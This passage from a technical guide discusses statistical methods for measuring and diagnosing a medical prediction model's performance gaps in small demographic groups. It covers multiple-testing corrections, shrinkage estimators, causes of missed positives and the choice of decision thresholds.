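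Their alternative applies the same minimum standard to every group and makes the uncertainty explicit. An "optimist" presumes that the model meets the standard until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes that it does not. If accuracy or sensitivity *m* is estimated from *n* cases, the optimist accepts any standard up to *m* + 1.64√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), and the pessimist accepts only standards up to *m* − 1.64√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*). For the screening model's sensitivity in group B, the optimist's limit is 1 and the pessimist's is 0.59.

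The choice between them determines who is disadvantaged by missing data. Under the optimist's rule, a developer with few test cases passes easily and has a reason not to look for more. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this concern on benchmark data sets and found that the optimist's score generally rose as they added data. But they also used the added data for training, so the models were improving. A developer who has a finished model and lacks only test cases still has a reason not to look for more. For a medical model, the pessimist's rule seems the better default, since the developer is the one who can gather more evidence.

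### Testing many groups at once

At the usual 5% level, testing 60 groups that a model serves equally well would still produce about three false findings of disparity. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 95%. The size-adaptive test adjusts for each group's size but not for the number of groups.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 groups, a disparity is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/60, or 0.00083. The *Holm–Bonferroni* procedure, which meval uses, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Holm–Bonferroni gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and sometimes finds more real disparities.

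Both corrections greatly reduce power in small groups. For example, an exact binomial test can compare the sensitivity in a group with 8 positives to 0.80. Without correction, the test shows a disparity if the model finds 3 or fewer of the positives. With the Bonferroni correction for 60 groups, it does so only if the model finds 1 or none. If the group's true sensitivity were 0.50, the chance of detecting the disparity would fall from 36% to under 4%. The correction would also raise the resolution limit in the earlier example from 35 members to 73.

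The better approach is to run fewer tests. Comparing every pair of 60 groups would take 1,770 tests. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox instead compares each group with its opposite on every attribute, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This takes one test per group, but it leaves out women aged 25 and over and men under 25. Users can also set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. Sutariya and Petersen warn against picking groups to test after looking at the results, because noticing a gap among 60 groups is already an informal test. An evaluator with a reason to worry about women over 80 should name that group in advance and test it separately.

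Another option is to test all the groups together. Herlihy and colleagues do this by checking whether a regression predicts a model's performance better when it includes race, age and gender. In the diabetes data, adding these variables significantly improved the prediction of accuracy and of the false-alarm rate, but not of the share of positives missed. The researchers attribute the last result to samples that were too small, not to the model missing the same share of positives in every group.

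The choice of correction also depends on how a positive result will be used. A regulator who will penalise a developer needs few false alarms, so Holm–Bonferroni is appropriate. A developer who is only deciding which groups to investigate can accept some false alarms and use a more lenient method, such as one that limits the expected share of false findings among the groups flagged.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

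All the methods so far use only a group's own cases to estimate its performance. *Hierarchical* and regression methods also use the other groups, on the assumption that a model that finds 80% of positives in most groups probably finds a similar share in the next one. The basic formula is a weighted average,

estimate = *w* × (the group's own result) + (1 − *w*) × (the result across groups), with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *λ*).

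Here *n* is the number of cases in the group, and *λ* sets how strongly the estimate depends on the other groups. *MESD* (2026), a metric for comparing how stable a model's explanations are across groups, applies this formula to every cell, so the estimate for a group's positives uses only positives from other groups.

Suppose the sensitivity across groups is 0.80 and *λ* is 10. Each group's estimate then starts with 10 imaginary patients, 8 of whom the model found. If the model finds 3 of 10 real patients in a group, the estimate is (8 + 3)/(10 + 10), or 0.55. If it finds 30 of 100, the estimate is 38/110, or 0.35, because the imaginary patients matter less as real ones accumulate. Setting *λ* to 10 amounts to assuming that the true sensitivities of different groups typically differ from 0.80 by about 0.12. Most methods estimate this spread from the data.

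Three papers develop the idea for evaluating models:

- Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, fit a statistical model to the scores that a classifier gives to positives and negatives, with effects for each demographic attribute and for pairs of attributes. They then calculate AUROC, precision and the false-alarm rate from the fitted model.
- Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that predicts each group's result from its race, age and gender, plus a separate term for each exact combination. A penalty shrinks the terms that the data do not support. With no penalty, the method returns each group's own result, and with a very large one it gives every group the same result.
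- Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, treat each group's result as the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each attribute and an effect for the combination. Their method estimates how large each kind of effect tends to be, and can also use summary results from other organisations that have tested the same model.

All three reduced the average error of the estimates, mostly in small groups. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 5,000 admissions from a set of 73,988 to compare each estimate with the value in the full set. Their regression was much more accurate than each group's own results, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, and so were two classical shrinkage formulas that are simpler to apply. Confidence intervals narrowed by at most 20% and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower but missed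 the true value too often.

SureMap gained most from outside data. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on census data from California and estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. When they kept only a tenth of the data, pooling information across states halved the typical error of the estimates compared with using each group's data alone. It improved the estimates in 48 of the 50.

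There is less evidence for the rare-label case. SureMap's main experiments estimate overall error rates, not sensitivity. Herlihy and colleagues tested the share of positives missed, but their weights assume that uncertainty depends on a group's total size. Where base rates differ, uncertainty depends on the number of positives, so an evaluator should use that number instead.

### Can borrowing hide a badly served group?

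In the example, the model found 3 of 10 patients and the estimate was 0.55. If the model really fails this group, perhaps because the illness looks different in women over 80, borrowing has hidden almost half of the gap. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which estimates school test results for small groups of pupils, also found in simulations that strong pooling increased the error when a very small group differed from those it borrowed from. The paper's own method borrows more when the groups appear more similar, but similarity is hard to judge with very few cases.

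Khodak and colleagues reply that evaluators must look at confidence intervals as well as estimates. This works in the example because the 95% credible interval around 0.55 runs from about one third to about three quarters, which excludes 0.80. But the interval also depends on *λ*. With 100 imaginary patients instead of 10, the estimate would be 83/110, or 0.75, and the interval would include 0.80.

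As a stronger safeguard, Miller and colleagues check, for each group, whether the fitted model predicts held-out scores better than a simple description of that group's own scores does. If the model does worse, they advise revising it or going back to the group's own result. In their simulations, an evaluation model that left out real interactions between attributes was less accurate than the raw results, and the check detected this. But the check needs enough cases to work, and a group with three positives will rarely have them.

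Among 60 equally well-served groups with 8 positives each, several will look badly served by chance, and shrinking their results towards the average corrects most of those errors. Shrunken estimates are therefore better for describing how performance varies across many groups, but a group's own count and Wilson interval should come first when deciding whether it needs attention. For example, if a model finds 3 of a group's 10 positives, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 0.11 to 0.60. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would find 3 or fewer in less than one in a thousand such samples, so the result justifies an investigation whatever the shrunken estimate is.

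## Finding out why a model misses the rare label in one group

The cause of a group's low sensitivity matters because each remedy works for only some causes. Lowering the threshold helps if the model already scores group B's patients above its healthy members, but not if scores in the group are random. More training data helps if the model was trained on too few of the group's patients, but not if their records contain no sign of the illness. Several causes can act at once, so an evaluator should work through all five questions below even after finding one cause.

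### Does the gap come from the make-up of the groups?

Some gaps would remain even if training had gone perfectly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studies the best possible predictor, a model that gives each person the true probability of being positive given their record. The paper examines six ways groups can differ, and this predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of them.

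One of the six is *covariate shift*, in which people with the same record have the same risk whichever group they belong to, but the groups contain different mixes of records. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with an abnormal blood test are ill, compared with 2% of people with a normal one. A model flags everyone with an abnormal result, and these results are common in group A and rare in group B.

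| Per 1,000 people | Abnormal tests | Ill with abnormal test | Ill with normal test | Base rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 | 288 | 10 | 30% | 0.97 |
| Group B | 50 | 30 | 19 | 5% | 0.61 |

The model makes the same prediction for any two people with the same blood test result, and no rule based on that test does better, short of flagging everyone. The model still misses 39% of the patients in group B and 3% of those in group A.

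Under *label shift*, the groups have different base rates, but people with the illness have the same mix of records in both groups, and so do people without it. An infection that is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in everyone would be an example. Under label shift, any model that does not use group membership, even a poor one, has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. The screening model fits this pattern. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider label shift a reasonable assumption in many clinical settings, because the illness causes what is in the record. The assumption is less natural when the record describes causes of a later event, such as age and smoking before a heart attack.

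A model that uses group membership can create a gap under label shift. The same symptoms imply a lower risk of illness in a group where the illness is rarer, so the model should lower its probabilities there. Flores and colleagues correct for a change in base rate by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. A record that corresponds to a 50% risk in group A corresponds to an 11% risk in group B.

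Pfohl and colleagues simulated label shift between two groups with base rates of 50% and 10%. Under their settings, at a threshold of 0.5, the best predictor that doesn't use group membership finds 72% of positives in both groups. The best predictor that does use it finds 84% in the group with the 50% base rate and 46% in the group with the 10% base rate.

*Weighted evaluation* tests whether a gap persists among comparable people:

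1. Choose a control variable, such as the record, the label or the model's score.
2. Train a second model to predict group membership from the control variable.
3. Weight each person in the whole test set by their predicted probability of belonging to the group.
4. Compute the metric with these weights and subtract it from the group's own result.

A difference near zero means the control variable accounts for the gap. In the blood-test example, the weights for group B are 0.09 for people with an abnormal result and 0.65 for everyone else. The weighted sensitivity of the whole population is 0.61, the same as group B's, so the gap disappears. The remedy in that case is a new measurement that identifies patients whose blood tests are normal.

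Weighting by the label instead can explain gaps in accuracy. When the data are weighted to have 5% positives, the screening model's accuracy is 89.5%, the same as in group B. The always-no model's weighted accuracy is 89.7%, compared with 95.0% in group B, so its gap remains. Weighting by the label cannot explain a gap in sensitivity, because all positives get the same weight.

Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to California census data and reported results by race and ethnicity. Differences in people's records explained much of the gap between groups when the model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same record therefore had different chances of having public insurance depending on their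 group, which suggests looking for a missing variable or using group membership in the model.

Under covariate shift, the method does not distinguish a good model from a badly trained one. Suppose a second test caught half of the patients with normal blood tests, and the model ignored it. The model would then miss about 10 of the 49 patients in group B and 5 of the 298 in group A that it could have caught, but the gap between the groups would still vanish after weighting by the record. The method is also uninformative when the record identifies the group. If the record contains age and sex, women over 80 can only be compared with women over 80, so the difference is zero by construction.

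Selection bias is harder to handle, because the people missing from the data cannot be reweighted. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the negatives from both groups but only 50% of the positives from one and 25% from the other. If groups A and B had lost patients at these rates, their observed base rates of 30% and 5% would correspond to true rates of 41% and 14%. A model that fitted the data perfectly would understate the odds of illness 1.6-fold in group A and 3.2-fold in group B. The evaluator could not detect this from the data alone and would need outside evidence, such as a survey that tests a random sample of the group. Selection that depends only on the record or the group does not distort the probabilities of the best predictor that uses both.

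The same distinctions apply to a model's decline after it moves to a new hospital. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes tests of whether a shift in a few variables explains the decline in every subgroup. Under these tests, a set of variables remains a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. In a group with few cases, the data would rarely rule out any set, leaving many possible explanations.

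### Do the group's positives rank above its negatives but below the threshold?

In the label-shift simulation, the best predictor that uses group membership has an AUROC of 0.92 in both groups, but its sensitivity is 84% in one and 46% in the other. The predictor ranks people equally well in both groups, while a threshold of 0.5 suits only the group where half the people are positive.

An evaluator can check for this by comparing the scores of a group's positives and negatives. Suppose the always-no model gives group B's 10 patients scores between 0.12 and 0.45, and 180 of its 190 healthy people score below 0.12. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 would catch every patient, with 10 false alarms. If the patients were scattered evenly through the ranking, flagging the higher-scoring half of the group would catch only about five of them, no better than choosing half the group at random.

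Group B, with 10 positives and 190 negatives, has enough patients to check whether the model ranks them better than chance. In a group this size, a model that scores people at random has an average AUROC of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.09, so it is very unlikely to reach 0.80 by luck. But ten positives are too few to distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one.

Calibration helps show whether the model's scores are too low or its threshold is too high. If 5% of group B is ill but the model's probabilities for the group average 1%, the scores are too low and need correcting. If the probabilities also average 5%, the scores may be right, and the threshold is too high for an illness where missing a patient is much worse than raising a false alarm.

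### Was the boundary fitted to other people?

A model trained on everyone learns one boundary between the records it labels positive and those it labels negative. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that this boundary can put a small group's positives on the negative side even with unlimited training data. The proof is for a model that uses the record but not group membership and predicts positive at a probability of 0.5 or more.

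The first mechanism is a difference in base rates. The odds of illness are 30 to 70 in group A and 5 to 95 in group B, so the odds ratio (OR) is 8.1. Giving group B the same base rate as group A would mean multiplying its patients by 8.1, from 10 to about 81. Consider all the patients with a particular kind of record, and let ω be the share of them who belong to group B. Multiplying group B's patients by OR multiplies the number of patients with that record by 1 − ω + OR × ω, and the number of healthy people stays the same. The log-odds of illness for that record therefore rise by

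log(1 + (OR − 1) × ω).

| Group B's share of patients with this record (ω) | Rise in log-odds | Lowest probability that rises to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (its share of all patients) | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 0.11 |

If group B's patients have the same kinds of record as group A's, equalising the base rates barely changes the predicted probabilities, because group B supplies only 10 of the 2,950 patients. The probabilities change much more for group B patients whose records are of a kind seldom found in group A. The probability for such a patient might rise from 0.11 under the present model to 0.50 after the base rates are equalised.

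Ma and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the gap in sensitivity, under four main conditions:

- Group A has the higher base rate, and every kind of record occurs among both positives and negatives.
- For every record with a predicted probability just below 0.5 (in the running example, from 0.11 to 0.50), group B's share of the positives exceeds its share of all positives by at least some amount κ.
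- Enough positives have predicted probabilities just below 0.5. Their density there, measured on the log-odds scale, is at least *c*.
- After balancing, the model still finds at least as large a share of group A's positives as of group B's.

The gap is then at least κ*c* / (*a* × *b*) × log(1 + (OR − 1)(*b* + κ)), where *a* and *b* are the two groups' shares of all positives. For a model trained on finite data, the bound falls by an error term that shrinks with more data but does not reach zero if the model cannot represent the true probabilities.

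The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which an evaluator can partly check. In the running example, group B makes up 0.3% of all patients but 1.7% of those the always-no model misses (10 of 598). This excess is consistent with the condition but does not establish it, because the theorem requires the excess at every record in the range.

The second mechanism is group size. Suppose the same record means a 20% risk in group A and a 90% risk in group B, and is equally common in both. If group A makes up 98% of the training data, a model that does not know the group predicts 21%. If the groups were the same size, it would predict 55%, enough to flag the record. Ma and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the gap in sensitivity grows at least in proportion to how far group A's share exceeds one half. Their proof also requires that, just below the boundary, the same record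 means a higher risk in group B than in group A. A low base rate in group B makes this less likely, so in the running example the mechanism operates only where a symptom is a much stronger sign of illness in group B.

Ma and colleagues simulated both mechanisms with logistic regression. When they reduced group B from 3,000 to 60 of the 6,000 training cases and kept the base rates equal, the gap generally widened while overall performance stayed fairly stable. When they instead reduced group B's positives from 1,500 to 30, the gap widened at first and then narrowed, because sensitivity was collapsing in both groups.

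A direct test is to retrain the model with each of group B's positives counted 8.1 times and evaluate it on people left out of training. If the ranking within group B improves, the old boundary was the problem, and reweighting or resampling may help. If every score in the group rises but the ranking stays the same, a lower threshold would have the same effect without retraining. Balancing may leave part of the gap in place, as it did in Ma and colleagues' simulations, because it changes how much each cell counts but not the features of the patients in it.

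### Is there too little data, too simple a model, or an unpredictable outcome?

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into parts with different remedies. They imagine training the same kind of model many times on different samples of the same size. The *main prediction* for a person is the label most of these models predict, and the *optimal prediction* is the more likely label given that person's record.

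- *Noise* is the chance that the optimal prediction is wrong. It falls only if someone measures new variables.
- *Bias* is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 otherwise. It suggests that the model is too simple for the group.
- *Variance* is the share of models that disagree with the main prediction. More training data from the group reduces it.

If a person has a 20% risk of illness and 9 in 10 of the models predict "no", the optimal and main predictions are both "no", so bias is 0, noise is 0.20 and variance is 0.10. The expected error is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26. Chen and colleagues attribute 0.10 of this to variance and 0.16 to noise. The noise share is below 0.20 because a model that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck.

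The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. If the noise differs, closing the gap requires new information or extra bias or variance. The same decomposition works for positives alone, which is the relevant case for a rare label. In the blood-test example, the best rule misses 39% of group B's patients and 3% of group A's, and that gap is entirely due to noise.

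Variance is the easiest part of the error to estimate, by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise and bias are hard to separate, but noise is the same for every model that uses the same variables. So if a more flexible model finds more of group B's positives at the same specificity, the simpler one had too much bias or variance.

A *learning curve* shows whether more data would help. The evaluator trains on increasingly large samples, measures each group's error on held-out people and fits

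error = α × *n*^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of training cases. The first term disappears as data accumulate, while δ is the bias and noise that remain. On the Adult income data, Chen and colleagues found that increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%. On the full data the model missed 39% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women. The fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data.

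Chen and colleagues then looked at which people accounted for the gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. They suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help.

One hospital study used notes from the first 48 hours in intensive care for 25,879 adults in Boston. A logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words predicted which patients would die in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.81. Error rates differed among the five ethnic groups. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates even though their death rates were almost the same (10.9% and 10.3%), so base rates did not explain that gap. More training data lowered the error in every group and narrowed some of the gaps.

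Cancer patients were an exception. Their error rate was 12% for Hispanic patients, 19% for white, 22% for Asian, 25% for Black and 30% for patients in the "other" category. Learning curves suggested that more data would not reduce these errors, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting new variables, such as laboratory results and more detailed histories. In a separate study of book reviews, the obvious remedy was to collect more reviews of women's books. Error was higher for these reviews, which made up 18% of the data, but the learning curves for the two groups levelled off at almost the same point.

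These hospital error rates count false alarms and missed deaths together. When Chen and colleagues looked at missed deaths alone, the confidence intervals for the ethnic groups overlapped, except for Asian patients. The model missed a smaller share of their deaths, but this exception rests on few cases, since only 583 patients were Asian and about 83 of them died. A diagnosis of total error may therefore have little to do with the rare label.

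Training a separate model for each group can reduce bias but raises variance. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate models increased the error in both groups. In Pfohl and colleagues' census data, however, they improved calibration in the smallest group, which had 8,910 people in the income task. Group B has only 10 positives, so a model trained on it alone would almost certainly be worse than a shared one.

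### Are the labels wrong?

A model can also miss a group's positives because they were recorded as negatives, for instance when doctors underdiagnose an illness in that group. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by adding label errors to a set of about 192,000 mammograms. Their model predicted whether breast tissue was dense. They grouped the images by the maker of the imaging machine, which a second model could identify perfectly from the images. For comparison, they also divided the images into three random groups, which no model could tell apart.

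In one group at a time, they changed the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories. They set the model's threshold to give 10% false alarms on a validation set whose labels were either correct or had the same errors. The table shows sensitivity in the affected group, always measured against the correct labels.

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | No errors | Errors in training only | Errors in training and validation |
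|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

When a model can recognise a small group, the damage from wrong labels in that group occurs during training. The model learns that dense tissue in Fujifilm images is often labelled "not dense". Setting the threshold on correct labels does not undo this, because the other 97% of the images determine the threshold. Sensitivity for the other two makers hardly changed.

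For the largest group, most of the loss of sensitivity comes from the threshold. With 30% of the Hologic patients in that category mislabelled, roughly 19% of all images labelled "not dense" were actually dense. A good model flags these dense images, and the validation set counts them as false alarms. To keep false alarms at 10%, the threshold has to rise until about half of these dense images fall below it. Errors in a random third lowered sensitivity by about 9 points in all three random groups, because the model could not confine the errors to one group.

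A small demographic group may resemble the Fujifilm group if the model can recognise its members. Stanley and colleagues note that models can identify self-reported race from chest X-rays almost perfectly, but are much worse at identifying sex from retinal photographs. They assumed that the original labels were correct and tested only one error rate, in one direction, on groups defined by machine, so the effect in a demographic group could be much larger or smaller.

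The test labels usually contain the same errors, so measuring sensitivity does not expose them. The evaluator needs a second source of labels, such as an independent specialist who does not see the model's prediction. In group B, the specialist could re-examine the 19 people counted as the screening model's false alarms. If 4 of them were ill, the group would have at least 14 patients instead of 10, and precision would be 12/27, or 0.44, instead of 0.30. Re-examining only the people the model flagged would make sensitivity look too high, so the specialist should also examine a random sample of the 173 people it did not flag.

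### Causes, signs and remedies

| Cause | Sign | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Different base rate, similar patients | Equal sensitivity and specificity, unequal accuracy or precision | None for the model |
| Different mix of records | Gap disappears after weighting by the record | New variables for the patients the record does not identify |
| Patients missing from the data | Outside survey finds a different base rate | Data collected without that selection |
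| Threshold too high for the group | High AUROC within the group, low sensitivity | Correct the probabilities or lower the threshold |
| Boundary fitted to other people | Ranking within the group improves when its positives count more in training | Reweighting or resampling |
| Too little training data | Retrained models disagree, and the learning curve is still falling | More cases from the group, above all positives |
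| Model too simple | Flat learning curve, but a more flexible model does better | A different model |
| Unpredictable outcome | Flat learning curve, and no model does better | New variables |
| Wrong labels | Independent reviewers disagree with the recorded labels | Relabel the group's cases, including those used to set the threshold |

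## Moving the decision threshold

Lowering the threshold is the easiest way to reduce missed positives because it needs no retraining or new training data. A lower threshold flags the next people in the model's ranking, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which amounts to flagging anyone whose probability is above 0.5. That threshold can make a good model useless in a skewed group. Correct probabilities in group B average 5%, so a model may rank the group's patients well and still flag none of them, because none has a probability above 0.5.

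The right threshold follows from the costs. Suppose a person has probability *p* of being ill. Flagging the person costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm) on average, and not flagging costs *p* × (cost of a miss). Flagging is cheaper when *p* is above

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Flagging someone with a 15% risk then has an expected loss of 0.85, against 1.35 for not flagging them, so flagging is better even though the person is probably healthy. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is more likely legitimate than fraudulent. If false alarms are worse than misses, the threshold rises above one half. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a threshold of 0.80 when false alarms are four times as bad as misses.

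Correct decisions can also be followed by bad outcomes, since some patients die even after early detection. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) account for this in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% after a missed cancer, 15% after a detected one and 5% after unnecessary surgery. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers that chance by 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

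| ADNEX threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (from the costs) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 31% (fewest mistakes) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

A threshold of 50% would miss 24% of the cancers, compared with 2% at the cost-based threshold.

Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, whether or not anyone chose it. Some guidelines suggest considering statins at a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease, and *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* calculates that this threshold implies a miss is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. By the same formula, the 3% threshold in cancer referral guidelines implies a ratio of about 32. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* argues for replacing the single 3% threshold with thresholds based on cost-effectiveness for each group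 or cancer site.

### The probabilities have to be right

The formula applies to a person's true risk, so it works on a model's scores only if the model is calibrated. A calibrated model makes the fewest mistakes at a threshold of about 50%. In the ADNEX table, the model made the fewest at 31%, which suggests that its probabilities were too low for those patients.

Calibration matters only around the threshold. Flores and colleagues note that a correct ranking is enough elsewhere, because with a 10% threshold, a person with a true risk of 60% gets flagged whether the model estimates 40% or 90%. If a model understates risk in a regular way, a developer can either correct the probabilities or, equivalently, move the threshold to the score at which the true risk is 10%. Suppose a model halves the odds of illness for everyone in group B. It reports a true risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, as odds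 of 1 to 18, so the right threshold for group B's scores is 1/19, or about 0.053.

### Rare findings on chest X-rays

In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how many misses come from the threshold alone. They trained neural networks to detect many findings at once on chest X-rays and counted the patients with rare findings whom the networks failed to flag. They used two image collections and defined rare findings in each by how often they appeared in its training data.

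| | VinDr-CXR | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,500 | 78,946 |
| Findings (of which rare) | 15 (5) | 40 (13) |
| Positives for the rare findings | 56 | 2,889 |
| Positives per rare finding | 3–19 | 48–454 |
| Groups compared | sex, age | sex, age, race, insurance |

The study goes up a ladder of six steps, all with the same network design:

1. The standard loss, which treats every finding alike.
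2. *Asymmetric loss*, which gives less weight to easy negatives.
3. Asymmetric loss with extra weight on rare findings.
4. Group DRO, a method that trains for the worst-served group, as a comparison.
5. Asymmetric loss with weights for each combination of finding and group, based on how many training cases it has.
6. The network from step 5, with new thresholds for the rare findings.

In steps 1 to 5, each finding's threshold is the one with the highest F1 on validation images. In step 6, the threshold for each rare finding is the one that maximizes sensitivity in the group where sensitivity is lowest, provided precision is at least 5%. That permits up to 19 false alarms for every correct detection. Each finding has the same threshold for all groups.

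The table shows the *miss rate*, which is one minus sensitivity, for the rare findings.

| Step | VinDr, all patients | VinDr, worst sex group | VinDr, worst age group | MIMIC, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard loss | 0.665 | 0.705 | 0.822 | 0.859 |
| 2. Asymmetric loss | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.864 |
| 3. Weights by finding | 0.614 | 0.613 | 0.756 | 0.851 |
| 4. Group DRO | 0.540 | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.888 |
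| 5. Weights by finding and group | 0.471 | 0.507 | 0.633 | 0.866 |
| 6. Step 5 with new thresholds | 0.269 | 0.157 | 0.133 | 0.741 |

Steps 5 and 6 use identical scores, so the new thresholds caused the whole drop in the share of rare findings missed, from 0.471 to 0.269 on VinDr-CXR and from 0.866 to 0.741 on MIMIC-CXR. The 95% interval for the improvement on VinDr-CXR is 4 to 35 percentage points. The new thresholds also helped the other networks on MIMIC-CXR. With them, the network from step 2 missed 0.731 of the rare findings, slightly less than in step 6, so the weights by group added nothing on that dataset.

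Moving the threshold produced a large number of alerts. On VinDr-CXR, the networks raised 4.9 alerts for rare findings per 100 images at step 5 and 38.9 at step 6, or about 580 alerts in a test set with 56 real findings. A stricter minimum precision of 10% cut the alerts to 18.2 per 100 and raised the miss rate only from 0.269 to 0.313, which looks like the better tradeoff for most clinics. On MIMIC-CXR, alerts rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images. The stricter setting cut them to 7.1, with a miss rate of 0.811. Pham and colleagues treat the setting as a policy choice that clinicians should make.

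The VinDr-CXR figures are based on very few patients. The headline miss rate appears to be a plain average over the five rare findings. One of these, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), has three positives in the test set, so detecting one more or one fewer would move the average by almost 7 percentage points. Over the whole ladder, the miss rate fell from 0.895 to 0.158 for calcification, which has 19 positives, and from 0.818 to 0.091 for consolidation, which has 11. It changed little for pneumothorax, which has 7.

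The results by group are even weaker. Many combinations of group and finding have five or fewer positives. Only 49% of the VinDr-CXR test images carry usable information about sex, and 69% have no age, which probably explains why the worst age group at step 6 in the table has a lower miss rate than all patients together. Pham and colleagues also caution that they tested one network design on past data, and present the method as a way to measure missed findings, not as a remedy ready for hospitals.

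### Separate thresholds for each group

If a model is calibrated in every group and a given error is equally harmful in every group, a single threshold gives each group its highest net benefit, as Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. Separate thresholds can be justified when one of those conditions fails, or when someone wants equal error rates for their own sake.

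Miscalibration is the most common reason to set different thresholds for different groups. A model that ignores group membership will understate risk in some groups and overstate it in others. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening in the United States. If the risk score leaves out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get one that did them more harm than good. Lowering the threshold for Asian patients would fix part of this, as would adding race and ethnicity to the model.

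The harms and benefits of acting on a prediction can also differ between groups. A treatment may work better in one group, or a false alarm may do more damage, as with surgery on frail patients. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) lets each group have its own treatment effect and threshold. It also considers a shortage of lung cancer scans. Under its models, everyone with a risk above 1.5% would ideally be scanned, which is just under 5% of people, but in the shortage only 3% can be. The paper compares the reasonable ways to divide these scans between the most deprived fifth of the population and everyone else. It measures benefit in units equal to the difference between an untreated ill person and a healthy one. The choice changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 units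 per 10,000 people and the overall benefit by at most 0.8, so favouring the most deprived patients reduced the overall benefit very little.

Software can also choose thresholds to equalise error rates across groups. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) describes the Threshold Optimizer, which looks for a set of thresholds, one per group, that satisfies a rule such as equal sensitivity with as few errors as possible. Where no fixed thresholds satisfy the rule exactly, it can choose between thresholds at random, so two people with the same score in the same group may get different decisions.

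### The objection from equal risk

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that people with the same risk should get the same treatment. Suppose a model is calibrated in both groups of the running example, and a clinic uses a threshold of 0.10 in group A and 0.04 in group B to equalise sensitivity. A person in group B with a 5% risk then gets a follow-up test, while a person in group A with a 9% risk does not. The paper adds that unequal sensitivity does not prove a fault, as the blood-test example showed.

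The objection to separate thresholds is persuasive when the model's probabilities are correct. It does not apply to thresholds that correct for miscalibration, because in that case different scores correspond to the same risk, and a single threshold would treat equally ill people differently. The dispute therefore usually depends on whether the model is calibrated in the small group. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that separate standards may be justified where decisions have wider effects, such as lending that changes the distribution of wealth over the long run.

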